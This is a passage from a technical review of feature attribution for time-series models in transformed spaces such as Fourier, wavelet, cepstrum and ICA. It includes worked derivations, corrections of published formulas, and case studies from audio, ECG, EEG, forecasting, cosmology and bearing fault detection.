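A frequency scores highly if its wave tends to push samples in the direction that raises the output. Vielhaben and colleagues call the method DFT-LRP, after the discrete Fourier transform.

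To prove conservation, add the scores over all frequencies and swap the order of the two sums:

$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n} \sum_k a_{kn} = \sum_n \frac{R_n}{x_n} \, x_n = \sum_n R_n.$$

The Fourier transform of two numbers is their scaled sum and difference, so we can check the formula on the earlier example. Dividing the scores 3 and −1 by the inputs 3 and 1 gives ratios of 1 and −1. The sum has amplitude 2.83 and a score of $\frac{2.83}{1.41}(1 - 1) = 0$. The difference has amplitude 1.41 and a score of $\frac{1.41}{1.41}(1 + 1) = 2$, as before.

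In a longer signal, each frequency has a mirror image with the same score. Software therefore needs to compute only half of the scores, but a plot of that half adds up to the full total only if it doubles the mirrored scores.

### Signs and constants in the published formulas

The published versions of this formula differ from each other and from the one above. The table shows what each gives for the two-number example, where the correct total is 2.

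| Formula | Factor before the sum | Phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived above | $r_k/\sqrt N$ | $+\varphi_k$ | 2 |
| Vielhaben and colleagues | $r_k$ | $-\varphi_k$ | 2.83 |
| Kechris and colleagues | $2 r_k$ | $+\varphi_k$ | 5.66 |

A wrong constant multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking of the frequencies stays correct. But the scores no longer add up to the output. With 8,000 samples, omitting the factor $1/\sqrt N$ makes them about 89 times too large.

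The sign of the phase matters more. It has no effect with two numbers, where both phases are zero, but in general

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N} \sum_k r_k \cos\!\left( \frac{2\pi k n}{N} - \varphi_k \right) = x_{N-n},$$

which is the signal played backwards (with $x_N$ meaning $x_0$). The proof of conservation then fails, because the inner sum no longer equals $x_n$. For example, take the four samples $(4, 3, 2, 1)$ and a model that simply returns the second one. Its output is 3, but with the minus sign and the correct constant, the frequency scores add up to 1, the value of the fourth sample. The scores for single frequencies also change, so their ranking can be wrong.

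The minus sign is probably a misprint, because Vielhaben and colleagues' separate formulas for the real and imaginary parts give a plus sign, and their proof of conservation requires one. Anyone who implements the method from the printed formula should check that the scores over frequencies have the same total as the scores over samples.

### Samples near zero

The ratio $R_n/x_n$ is hard to compute accurately when $x_n$ is near zero, which happens many times per second in a sound wave. Most LRP rules give scores of the form $R_n = x_n c_n$, so the exact ratio is the finite number $c_n$. But software that has stored only $R_n$ and $x_n$ has to divide one tiny number by another, which can magnify rounding errors. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator. Conservation then holds only approximately, because each sample's relevance is scaled by $x_n/(x_n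 + \epsilon)$, which is one half when $x_n = \epsilon$.

A sample of exactly zero has zero relevance, so its ratio of relevance to value is $0/0$, which Vielhaben and colleagues set to 0. This convention preserves the total relevance but can change how it is divided among the new features. For the model $x_1 - x_2$ at the input $(2, 0)$, gradient × input on the new coordinates gives 0 for the sum and 2 for the difference. The scores for the original inputs are 2 and 0, so the ratios are 1 and, by convention, 0, although the true slope for $x_2$ is −1. From these ratios, the formula gives 1 to the sum and 1 to the difference, even though the model's output doesn't depend on the sum.

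The error arises because waves can cancel at a sample. In this example, the sum contributes 1 to the second number and the difference contributes −1, so changing either would change the output even though that number is zero. The padded AudioMNIST recordings contain stretches of zeros, so the error can affect real explanations, though how much it changes them is unknown.

Software can avoid the division by keeping $c_n$ and inserting it directly into the formula for $R_k$. For gradient × input, $c_n$ is the slope, and for integrated gradients from a zero baseline it is the average slope along the path. LRP computes $c_n$ just before it multiplies by the sample.

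### Integrated gradients for complex numbers

Integrated gradients multiply a slope by the distance from the baseline, but both need a new definition when a feature is a complex number. The model's output is real, and a real-valued function of a complex variable has no ordinary complex derivative unless it is constant. Kechris and colleagues therefore treat each complex feature $z_k = p_k + i q_k$ as two real ones. With $z' = p' + i q'$ as the baseline and both slopes taken along the straight line from $z'$ to $z$, the score is

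$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \int_0^1 \left[ \frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k} (p_k - p_k') + \frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k} (q_k - q_k') \right] d\alpha.$$

This is the sum of the ordinary integrated gradients for the real and imaginary parts. Completeness therefore still holds, and the scores add up to $g(z) - g(z') = f(x) - f(x')$.

Kechris and colleagues also give a shorter form, using the derivative

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{2} \left( \frac{\partial g}{\partial p_k} - i \frac{\partial g}{\partial q_k} \right).$$

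If one multiplies this by $(z_k - z_k')$, the real part of the product is half the expression in square brackets above, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = 2 \, \mathrm{Re} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_k} (z_k - z_k') \, d\alpha.$$

For example, let $g(z) = |z|^2 = p^2 + q^2$, with $z = 3 + 4i$ and a baseline of 0. The real part receives 9 and the imaginary part 16, which add up to the output of 25. In the short form, the derivative at $\alpha z$ is $\alpha(3 - 4i)$. Multiplying it by $3 + 4i$ gives $25\alpha$, which integrates to 12.5, and the factor of 2 then gives 25.

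The factor 2 in Kechris and colleagues' frequency formula comes from this short form. A sample is the real part of a sum of complex waves, so its derivative with respect to $z_k$ contains a factor of ½. Their derivation omits this ½, which would have cancelled the 2.

PyTorch and TensorFlow can compute derivatives for complex numbers, but they return the complex conjugate of $\partial g/\partial z_k$, so a program has to reverse the sign of the imaginary part before using the short form.

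### Straight and curved paths

Integrated gradients over frequencies and an inspection layer on top of integrated gradients over time give the same scores if the transform is linear and the baseline is zero. The first method moves along a straight line in the explanation space, from $z'$ to $z$. When the inverse is linear, this corresponds to a straight line in the input space:

$$T^{-1}\big(z' + \alpha (z - z')\big) = x' + \alpha (x - x').$$

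The model therefore receives the same series of inputs in both cases and has the same average slopes $c_n$. For the Fourier transform with a zero baseline, both methods then give

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = \sum_n a_{kn} c_n, \qquad c_n = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_n} \, d\alpha.$$

This is the DFT-LRP formula with $R_n = x_n c_n$, so one set of average slopes over time is enough to compute the scores for any linear transform. Kechris and colleagues' general procedure instead runs the inverse transform and differentiates through it at every point on the path. This takes longer but also works for nonlinear transforms.

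However, Kechris and colleagues list different faithfulness scores for their method over frequencies and for integrated gradients with an inspection layer. Lower scores are better. On AudioMNIST, their method scores 0.19 for digits and the inspection layer scores 0.25. For the speaker's gender, the scores are 0.45 and 0.43. The two methods should score the same if the network and baseline are the same. But Kechris and colleagues took the inspection-layer scores from an earlier paper, so differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Division by zero-valued samples could also contribute.

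With a nonlinear transform, a straight line in one space is a curve in the other, and the scores can differ. The transform $z_1 = x_1$, $z_2 = x_2 - x_1^2$, for example, maps the input $(1, 2)$ to the description $(1, 1)$. Its inverse gives $x_2 = z_2 + z_1^2$, so the model $f(x) = x_2^2$ outputs 4 whether it is computed from the input or the description.

| | Path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,2)$ in the input space | Score of $z_1$ | Score of $z_2$ |
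|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on $g$ | $(\alpha,\ \alpha + \alpha^2)$ | 7/3 | 5/3 |
| Integrated gradients on $f$, then passed back | $(\alpha,\ 2\alpha)$ | 2 | 2 |

In the second row, $x_2$ first receives the full 4, which is then split equally between $z_1$ and $z_2$ because $z_1^2$ and $z_2$ each contribute 1 to $x_2$. In the first row, $z_1$ receives more because $z_1^2$ grows mostly near the end of the path, where the slope of $x_2^2$ is steepest. Both rows satisfy completeness and neither is wrong, but they measure slightly different things, so an explanation through a nonlinear transform should state which path it used.

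One nonlinear transform that Kechris and colleagues tried is the complex cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of a signal's Fourier transform and then applies the inverse Fourier transform. Silence cannot serve as the baseline, because its amplitude is zero at every frequency and zero has no logarithm. An all-zero cepstrum is possible, but it represents a single click, in which all frequencies are equally strong. A neutral baseline in the input space may therefore have no counterpart in the explanation space.

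### Which transforms qualify

The construction needs an invertible transform because the model needs an actual input. If a transform discards information, many inputs share the same description and $T^{-1}(z)$ is undefined. For example, Singh and colleagues also explained a fake-news classifier by topics, but an article's mix of topics does not determine its words. In such cases the explanation must also include the residual, the part of the input that the description leaves out. Without the residual, as Singh, Ha and Yu point out, a gradient method evaluates the model at a rebuilt input that differs from the original and may be unlike anything in the training data.

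Kechris and colleagues also require the transform and its inverse to be differentiable, but gradient methods differentiate only the inverse, because they use $T$ only to compute $z$. The accompanying software, esl-epfl's *Timeseries Saliency Maps* (2025), therefore requires only a differentiable inverse. A few isolated kinks in the inverse are harmless, and occlusion needs no derivatives at all.

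A harder problem is that some transforms have more than one inverse. This happens when the description contains more numbers than the input. The simplest case is a transform that writes down a single number twice, $z = (x, x)$. One can recover $x$ from the first copy, from the second or from their average. If the model returns $x$ unchanged and $x = 6$, gradient × input gives a different result for each inverse:

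| Inverse | Score of first copy | Score of second copy |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 6 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 6 |
| $(z_1 + z_2)/2$ | 3 | 3 |
| $2z_1 - z_2$ | 12 | −6 |

All four inverses rebuild the input exactly, and all four sets of scores add up to 6. We therefore can't use the model's output or completeness to tell which set is right.

A spectrogram with overlapping windows has the same property, even if it keeps the phases. In Becker and colleagues' spectrograms, for example, most samples lie in 13 windows. *Designing nearly tight window for improving time-frequency masking* (2018) explains that such a redundant transform has infinitely many dual windows, which are weighting functions used to rebuild the signal from its overlapping pieces. Each dual window defines a different inverse and can lead to different attributions.

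Vielhaben and colleagues give two inverses for the short-time Fourier transform. One transforms each window's frequencies back, adds the overlapping pieces and divides by the sum of the window weights. The other multiplies each piece by the window weights again before adding, which works only if the squared weights sum to 1 at every sample. Both work with half-sine windows that overlap by 50%. The table shows how each inverse splits a sample's relevance between two such windows when the sample's weights in them are 0.8 and 0.6.

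| Inverse | Rule | First window | Second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum of weights | 0.8 : 0.6 | 57% | 43% |
| Apply the weights twice | 0.64 : 0.36 | 64% | 36% |

The difference is modest here, but other inverses can produce larger differences. Total relevance is the same under both inverses because every exact linear inverse conserves it.

Audio engineers usually use the canonical dual window, which corresponds to the pseudo-inverse, a standard way to invert a redundant linear transform. This is the second row in the table above, and it takes the average in the example of the number written down twice. But *Designing Gabor windows using convex optimization* (2014) notes that the canonical dual window is often infinitely long, so engineers also look for shorter alternatives. An inverse's convenience for signal processing isn't evidence that it divides the credit correctly,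 so an explanation over an overlapping spectrogram should specify which inverse was used.

Redundancy also complicates changing a single feature. According to *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* (2021), not every table of complex numbers is the short-time Fourier transform of some signal, because overlapping windows must be consistent on the samples they share. If occlusion removes one entry, the windows are no longer consistent. The inverse still produces a signal, but transforming that signal again gives a different table from the edited one, and the removed entry may partly return. The model's response then reflects changes introduced by the inverse as well as the removal.

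Integrated gradients with silence as the baseline avoid part of this problem. Every point on the path from silence to the recording is the transform of a quieter version of that recording, so the overlapping windows agree. But the gradients along the path still describe changes to single entries and depend on the inverse transform.

The ambiguity disappears if each sample lies in exactly one rectangular window, because the description then has no redundancy and the inverse is unique. The scores within each window also add up to the total relevance of its samples, which Vielhaben and colleagues can guarantee only without overlap. They used such windows to evaluate their explanations of AudioMNIST digits, although the sharp window edges may have added spurious frequencies.

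## Choosing the transform

Every invertible transform gives a correct description of the same model, so the choice among them has to rest on other criteria, which often conflict.

The transform should produce features that readers already understand. Doctors think of a pulse as a rate, for example, so a frequency suits them better than a list of samples. An explanation is also easier to read if it is sparse, meaning that a few features receive nearly all the credit. A feature value of zero should mean that something is absent, because many attribution methods use zero as the baseline. The transform also needs an exact inverse, preferably a unique one, and enough resolution to separate the events or waves that matter.

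The table compares eight transforms on these points.

| Transform | One feature is | Zero means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | a wave that lasts for the whole signal | that wave is absent | does not show when something happened |
| Short-time Fourier | a wave within one window | that wave is absent from the window | window length; many inverses if windows overlap |
| Discrete wavelet | a short wave of one size and position | no variation of that size there | depends on the wavelet's shape and on small shifts |
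| Complex cepstrum | a regularity in the spectrum | a click, if all features are zero | undefined if any frequency has zero amplitude |
| Independent components | one source mixed into several channels | that source is silent | has to be estimated from the data |
| Trend and season | a slow drift or a repeating cycle | no drift or no cycle | all components have the same slopes |
| Differences | the change since the previous sample | no change | each feature affects all later samples |
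| Min-zero shift | the height above the lowest value | the lowest level | the stored minimum shifts the whole signal |

No transform does well on every point. Audio engineers know the overlapping spectrogram well, but it has infinitely many inverses. The complex cepstrum is useful when a source passes through a filter, as the sound of the vocal cords passes through the throat and mouth. The Fourier transforms of the source and filter multiply, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum, which makes the source and filter easier to separate. But the cepstrum cannot use silence as a baseline.

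### Wavelets and small shifts

*Time series generation with spectrally aligned latent flow matching* (2026) describes the Fourier transform as precise in frequency but insensitive to time, and wavelets as moderately precise in both. Large wavelets capture slow changes and small ones brief events, so a map over wavelets can show that a model used fine detail in one place and a broad shape in another. *WaveletDiff* (2025), a method for generating artificial time series, uses wavelets because each Fourier coefficient mixes brief events with long-term behaviour.

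The price is sensitivity to position. The simplest wavelet transform, Haar, replaces each pair of numbers with their average and half their difference, and then does the same with the averages. Here it describes the same pulse at two positions, one sample apart:

| Signal | Fine details | Coarse detail | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0, 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 0, 4, 4, 0 | −2, 2 | 0 | 2 |

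All the variation is coarse in the first signal and fine in the second. Two nearly identical recordings could therefore receive very different explanations, even if the model treats them alike. *HPMixer* (2026), a forecasting model, avoids this with a transform that computes the coefficients at every possible shift. But this transform produces more numbers than the signal contains, so using it in an explanation would bring back the problem of multiple inverses.

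*One Wave To Explain Them All* notes that the shape of the wavelet determines which structures stand out, and recommends choosing a wavelet to suit the application.

### Window length

A spectrogram requires a choice between precision in time and precision in frequency. A window of the signal can separate two waves only if it is long enough for them to differ by about one full cycle. A longer window separates closer frequencies, but it shows less precisely when they occurred.

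Vielhaben and colleagues measured this effect with their network that detects four frequencies, at 5, 16, 32 and 53 cycles over the signal. The localisation score is the share of positive relevance on the correct frequencies. The table gives this score for every method they tested except plain gradients.

| Transform | Little noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform of the whole signal | 0.94 | 0.80 |
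| Windows of half the signal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Windows of a quarter | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Windows of a tenth | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The network was the same in each column, so the drop comes from the transform. When the window is a tenth of the signal, two waves are distinguishable only if their frequencies differ by at least about ten cycles per signal. The waves with 5 and 16 cycles are only 11 apart, and much of the relevance spreads to frequencies next to the correct ones.

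With little noise, plain gradients scored 0.51 at every window length and beat the other methods at the shortest. They do not depend on how strongly each frequency is present, so the blurring of the signal's spectrum does not affect them.

The test shows only the drawback of short windows, because its waves never change and there is nothing to locate in time. Speech does change over time, and Becker and colleagues used windows of about 57 milliseconds for spoken digits. These windows separate frequencies about 18 Hz apart, so they can distinguish the harmonics of a voice, which are at least 85 Hz apart for typical speakers, and they are still short enough to follow the sounds within a word.

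The shape of the window also matters, because cutting a piece out of a signal adds frequencies that were not there, an effect called spectral leakage. According to Vielhaben and colleagues, a rectangular window separates close frequencies of similar strength well, but its leakage can hide a weak frequency far from a strong one. A half-sine window, which fades in and out, is better at revealing the weak frequency but worse at separating close ones.

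### Heart rate

Kechris and colleagues chose a different transform for each of three applications, based on what they wanted to know about the model. All three models take time samples as input.

For the heart-rate network described earlier, the question was whether it relied on the heartbeat or on interference such as movement. Over a short period, a clean signal is roughly a wave at the heart rate plus a weaker one at twice that rate, so frequencies were the natural choice.

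The researchers then tested the scores on recordings from 15 people. In a deletion test, they removed the highest-scoring features and measured how far the estimate moved. In an insertion test, they kept only those features and measured how far the new estimate was from the original. The table gives the average distances in beats per minute. The random features in the table are frequencies.

| Share of features | Test | Top frequencies | Top time points | Random frequencies |
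|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | Deletion | 66.39 | 10.13 | 8.53 |
| 3.125% | Insertion | 37.98 | 94.58 | 123.71 |
| 25% | Deletion | 133.56 | 50.86 | 37.03 |
| 25% | Insertion | 20.08 | 57.27 | 100.39 |
| 50% | Deletion | 127.13 | 104.84 | 68.34 |
| 50% | Insertion | 9.86 | 58.61 | 66.67 |

Deleting the highest-scoring 3% of frequencies moved the estimate almost eight times as far as deleting random ones, so the scores identify frequencies that the network relies on. The comparison with time points is harder to interpret because deleting a frequency changes every sample, while deleting a time point changes only one. Some of the gap may come from that difference rather than from the quality of the explanation.

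### Seizure detection

The second model is a transformer network that detects epileptic seizures from electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. Splitting the signal by frequency would not necessarily separate these sources, because their frequencies can overlap.

Kechris and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the recorded channels $X$ as a mixture $X = AS$ of sources $S$. ICA estimates a matrix $W = A^{-1}$ and recovers the sources as $S = WX$. It assumes that the sources are statistically independent, that their statistical properties stay constant and, in this version, that there are as many sources as channels. The inverse transform, $X = AS$, mixes the sources back into the channels.

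In one recording with 19 channels, the highest-scoring component contained most of the epileptic activity, visible as spikes and waves repeating about 4.5 times per second. The next four components scored much lower. Components with strong muscle activity scored close to zero, and the last one pushed the model slightly away from detecting a seizure.

The researchers tested this on one detected seizure from each recording session they used. Keeping only the top component changed the predicted seizure probability by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 for a random component. Deleting the top component changed it by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for a random one. The top component is thus nearly enough for the model to detect a seizure, but the small effect of deleting it suggests the other components often contain enough evidence too.

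The method depends on how well ICA separates the sources. Estimating $W$ has no exact solution, and different algorithms can give different components. If a component mixes epileptic and muscle activity, its score cannot show which of them the model used.

### Forecasts

The third model, TimesFM, is a general forecasting model trained on many time series. Kechris and colleagues gave it 512 points of an artificial series that combined exponential growth with a repeating cycle, and asked which of the two was harder for the model to forecast. Integrated gradients over time mostly highlighted the last few points, which did not show which component was harder, so Kechris and colleagues split the series into trend and season with STL, a standard method.

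For a forecast one step ahead, the trend contributed 7.5 units and the season −1.96, close to the true values. For a more distant point, the forecast error grew from 0.2 to 2.14. The trend's contribution was off by 21% and the season's by only 5.1%, so the researchers concluded that TimesFM underestimates the trend.

This conclusion relies on treating each attribution as the model's forecast of that component. The attributions add up to the forecast minus its value at the baseline, but a nonlinear model can combine trend and season, and integrated gradients then divide the joint effect between them. Forecasting a series with only the trend would provide a second check. The example also uses artificial data with a particularly clear division into two parts, which real series may not have.

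### When the inverse only adds components

Rezaei and Liu also split signals into components, using singular-spectrum analysis, and noticed a problem. The inverse just adds the components, so a small change to any of them at time $n$ has the same effect on the model. If $u_n^{(c)}$ is the value of component $c$ at time $n$, then

$$x_n = \sum_c u_n^{(c)}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial u_n^{(c)}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n} \quad \text{for every } c.$$

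Plain gradients therefore cannot tell the components apart. Methods that multiply the slope by the feature's value can, but only if one adds up the scores over time. The earlier model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ shows why. Its input $(3, 1)$ is the sum of a constant level $(2, 2)$ and a change $(1, -1)$. Gradient × input gives:

| Component | Score at time 1 | Score at time 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level (2, 2) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
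| Change (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The totals correctly show that the model ignores the level. However, the level has the larger absolute score at each time point, so a heatmap of the components would suggest that the model relies on it. The TimesFM study avoids this problem because it reports totals.

Rezaei and Liu correct the heatmaps by removing each component in turn and measuring how much the model's confidence drops. They multiply the component's scores by that drop and then rescale all the scores, so the result no longer satisfies completeness. With this correction, they found that a network distinguishing adults from newborns by their ECGs relied mainly on the repeating heartbeat rather than the slow drift. A network predicting whether the temperature at Los Angeles airport would rise or fall in the next hour relied mainly on the largest cycle. Both findings are plausible, but the drop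 in confidence already ranks the components, so the gradients only add information about when each one matters.

### The best space varies by dataset

Kechris and colleagues compared Fourier and cepstrum explanations with TIMING, a version of integrated gradients that scores time points. Their measure adds up how much the prediction changes as the highest-scoring features are replaced with average values, so a higher total is better.

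| Dataset | Time (TIMING) | Frequencies | Cepstrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAM (physical activity) | 0.463 | 0.207 | 1.183 |
| Boiler | 1.259 | 1.233 | 1.246 |
| Epilepsy | 0.057 | 0.141 | 0.795 |
| Wafer | 0.674 | 0.772 | 0.244 |
| Freezer | 0.409 | 0.252 | 0.646 |

The cepstrum came first on three datasets and frequencies on one, and the differences on Boiler were too small to matter. The replacement value also affects the results. Using zeros instead of averages raised the cepstrum's score on Wafer from 0.244 to 0.647.

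On AudioMNIST, the best space depended on the task, even though the recordings were the same. Lower is better in every column of this table. Complexity measures how widely the scores are spread.

| Space | Faithfulness, digit | Faithfulness, gender | Complexity, digit | Complexity, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 0.190 | 0.446 | 6.31 | 4.61 |
| Time and frequency | 0.099 | 0.429 | 5.14 | 3.78 |
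| Haar wavelets | 0.254 | 0.603 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Cepstrum | 0.097 | 0.505 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

The wavelet maps were by far the simplest but also the least faithful on both tasks. Comparing faithfulness across spaces is not entirely fair, for the same reason as with heart rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a simple map is a good one.

### Selection by sparsity

Rezaei and Liu nevertheless propose choosing the space automatically by a measure such as sparsity. They rescale the scores $E_i$ of the $n$ features to lie between 0 and 1 and compute

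$$\mathrm{Spr} = \left( \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - E_i)}{n - 1} \right)^{\beta}.$$

The earlier comparison of engine noise and kitchen appliances used this measure, which is higher for sparser explanations. The exponent $\beta > 1$ spreads out the values, which would otherwise mostly lie between 0.9 and 1.

They prefer this to Shannon entropy, the usual measure of complexity, because entropy depends on the number of features. On data from household devices, a map over time looked much simpler than a map over frequencies but had a higher entropy (3.50 against 3.35). The time map had twice as many features, and their many tiny scores added up. The preferred measure gave 0.80 for time and 0.40 for frequencies.

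The same effect may explain a puzzling result on spoken digits. Vielhaben and colleagues found that the entropy of LRP maps was 6.00 over frequencies, 6.69 over time and 7.26 over time and frequency. Yet the time-frequency maps had clear peaks, while the maps over time were almost uniform. The researchers suspected leakage from their rectangular windows. But the time-frequency maps also had more features, by their count 40,000, compared with 8,000 for time and 4,000 for frequencies. The time-frequency maps would be the most concentrated of the three relative to the maximum entropy possible for their number of features.

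To exclude sparse but irrelevant explanations, Rezaei and Liu set all features with non-negligible scores to zero and checked how often the predicted class changed. They ignored the sparsity of any combination for which the class changed in fewer than half of the cases. The table shows the sparsity of DeepLIFT explanations for one type of network, with a dash for excluded combinations. Rezaei and Liu did not test time-frequency maps on the shorter signals.

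| Data | Time | Frequency | Time-frequency | Difference | Min-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 0.87 | 0.87 | **0.93** | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Engine noise | 0.58 | **0.92** | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Hand movements | 0.44 | **0.92** | not tested | 0.65 | – |
| ECG5000 | – | – | not tested | **0.83** | 0.37 |
| Household devices | 0.67 | 0.60 | not tested | 0.65 | **0.77** |
| Earthquakes | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.67 | **0.90** |

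Most of these results are what one would expect from the data. For example, an ECG is nearly flat between beats, and a device that is switched off uses no power. The exception was hand movements, for which the researchers had expected differences to work best, but frequencies did. They suggest this is because the movements are slow, so only the lowest frequencies have noticeable scores.

The choice also depends on the attribution method. On ECG5000, the difference space had a sparsity of 0.83 with DeepLIFT but only 0.17 with plain gradients. This is probably because the inverse transform adds up all the changes so far, so the gradient for one change is the sum of the gradients for all samples from that point on. Neighbouring changes therefore have almost the same gradient.

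Whether the procedure can identify the best space also depends on the network. For a second type of network trained on engine noise, removing the features that DeepLIFT selected never changed the prediction in any of the five spaces, so the procedure gave no basis for choosing among them.

### An expert's choice in cosmology

Singh and colleagues left the choice of transform to specialists. Their network estimates the density of matter from maps of how mass is distributed across the sky. Astronomers make real maps of this kind by measuring how mass bends the light of distant galaxies. The researchers trained the network on 100,000 maps from ten simulated universes, and it explained 92% of the variation in density on a test set.

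Cosmologists usually summarise these maps by their power spectrum, which measures how much structure there is at each scale. The researchers therefore applied TRIM to frequency bands, partly to check that the network used physical structures rather than simulation errors. Importance peaked at a frequency of about $\ell = 10^4$ and declined above it. Larger structures are less informative because each map contains few of them, and the simulations lose detail at very fine scales. The peak also corresponds to galaxy clusters, which are known to be sensitive to the density of matter, and the importance of this scale grew with that density.

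The result is reassuring but does not rule out simulation errors. A wave at $\ell = 10^4$ is about 2.2 arcminutes long, less than three map pixels, so the network relied on structures near the maps' resolution limit.

The expert's choice also has a limitation, because the power spectrum ignores how waves line up to form shapes. Cosmologists already knew that other statistics, such as the number of peaks in a map, add information. TRIM keeps the phases in each frequency band, so a band's score can include the effect of such shapes, but a plot of importance against frequency cannot show the shapes themselves.

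### Learned transforms

A transform can also be learned. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* fits a wavelet to a trained network by minimising three terms together. The first penalises errors in rebuilding the input, the second keeps the wavelet mathematically valid and its coefficients sparse, and the third makes the network's TRIM scores sparse. On the cosmology problem, the method produced filters that resemble those astronomers use to find peaks, a shape that the frequency bands could not show.

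In a test with artificial data, the method came close to recovering the wavelet that had generated the labels, but the researchers set the penalty strengths by comparing the results with that wavelet, which is unknown in real problems. On recordings of a protein that helps transport material into cells, different penalties produced very different wavelets. The researchers chose the one that led to the best predictions. It responded to a slow build-up of the protein followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists expect.

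Simple models built on the learned wavelets also predicted better than the original networks. In cosmology, the error fell from 0.0116 to 0.0103. This makes them useful predictors, but a model that predicts better than the network must differ from it, so it isn't a reliable description of what the network does.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) learns a large dictionary of patterns using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input with a few dictionary entries and then rebuilds the input from them. A term in the training loss also encourages the explained model's output to be the same for the rebuilt input as for the original. Without this term, the faithfulness score, which measures how much the output changes when the relevant patterns are removed, fell from 2.12 to 1.31 on an artificial dataset.

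TimeSAE had the best average rank among eleven methods compared on five datasets, although CounTS scored higher on two of the datasets. But it rebuilds the input only approximately, and less accurately as the description becomes sparser. The explanation therefore applies to the model's behaviour on a slightly different input. The patterns also have no names at first, so users have to provide examples of a concept they know, and a classifier then learns which activations go with it.

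*FreqLens* (2026) builds the readable features into a new forecasting model, which learns frequencies that correspond to periods such as a day. A second path handles what the frequencies miss. On a group of electricity datasets, the frequency path had a weight of 0.50 to 0.71, so a list of the learned frequencies leaves out a substantial part of the forecast.

### Choosing the tidiest picture

With so many transforms available, a researcher can try them all and publish the one that makes the model look most sensible. This is a risk even with exact transforms. For any recording, one can rotate the coordinates so that the first axis points along the recording and every other coordinate is zero. With silence as the baseline, integrated gradients then assign the whole output to the first coordinate, whatever the model does. The transform is invertible and the explanation is complete and perfectly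 sparse, but it shows only that the model responded to its input.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a practical version of the problem with tabular data in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They explained a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, but it fell to fifth place when the researchers grouped ages into 12 intervals for the explanation. The model and its prediction stayed the same. A company could use this to hide age discrimination. Grouping differs from changing coordinates because it discards the exact age, and the explanation then uses a typical age for each interval. An invertible transform loses no information, but it still lets the researcher choose which features the reader sees.

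Choosing by sparsity does not solve this problem and can make it worse. The ECG network described earlier relied heavily on the average level of the signal, which is a single feature in the Fourier transform. In the difference space, the average is a weighted sum of all the features, so no single score would reveal the network's reliance on it. The difference space was usually the sparsest on the ECG data that Rezaei and Liu examined, so choosing a space automatically by sparsity could have hidden this shortcut.

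A better defence is to choose the feature space based on the research question, before anyone sees the maps. Kechris and colleagues treat this choice as part of the task. Their question is about heartbeat and movement, which gives them a reason to use frequencies regardless of how the map will look. Researchers who choose this way are less free to pick a flattering result, provided they record their choice in advance.

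However, it does not guarantee a good choice. Kechris and colleagues warn that a space based on wrong assumptions can produce clean but misleading maps. Asking about known causes can also miss unknown ones. For example, a search for heartbeat and movement would not reveal that a model relied on the average level. In such cases, it makes sense to choose several spaces in advance and report the maps for all of them, including the untidy ones.

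## Explaining part of a signal while the rest is held fixed

Some of the descriptions that experts use leave out too much for anyone to rebuild the signal from them. The amplitudes of a sound's frequencies, for example, do not determine its phases. A model can still run on such a description if the program stores the missing part and puts it back. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, define a mapping that splits the input $x$ into a readable part $z$ and a residual $r$, together with a function $U$ that rebuilds the input from the two:

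$$T(x) = (z, r), \qquad U(z, r) = x.$$

The function to explain is then $g(z) = f(U(z, r))$, with $r$ fixed at its value for the recording being explained. As with an invertible transform, the model does not change, but only the features in $z$ receive scores.

Singh and colleagues had earlier suggested a simpler residual, the difference between the input and an approximation rebuilt from the description. If the description keeps only the ten strongest frequencies of a recording, the residual is everything else, and adding it to the approximation restores the recording. Decker and colleagues wanted to explain models that detect damaged ball bearings from vibrations, so they needed a residual that multiplies the readable part.

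### Why a cracked ring produces regular impacts

In a typical bearing, the inner ring turns with a shaft, the outer ring stays still and balls roll between them. If the outer ring has a crack, every ball hits the crack as it rolls past. The rate of these impacts depends only on the shaft speed and the bearing's geometry.

Suppose the shaft turns $f_r$ times per second and the bearing has $n$ balls of diameter $d$, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter $D$. The inner ring's surface moves at speed $\pi (D - d) f_r$. A ball rolling between this surface and the still outer ring moves at half that speed, so it completes $\tfrac{1}{2} f_r (1 - d/D)$ rounds per second. All $n$ balls pass the crack in each round, which gives the ball-passing frequency of the outer ring (BPFO):

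$$\mathrm{BPFO} = \frac{n}{2} f_r \left( 1 - \frac{d}{D} \right).$$

A companion study, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (Decker, Lebacher and Tresp, 2023), gives a general formula that also covers bearings whose balls press on the rings at an angle. The bearings in the experiment below have eight balls, each 6.75 mm in diameter, on a circle 28.55 mm in diameter. Their BPFO is 76.4 Hz at 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm) and 45.8 Hz at 900 rpm.

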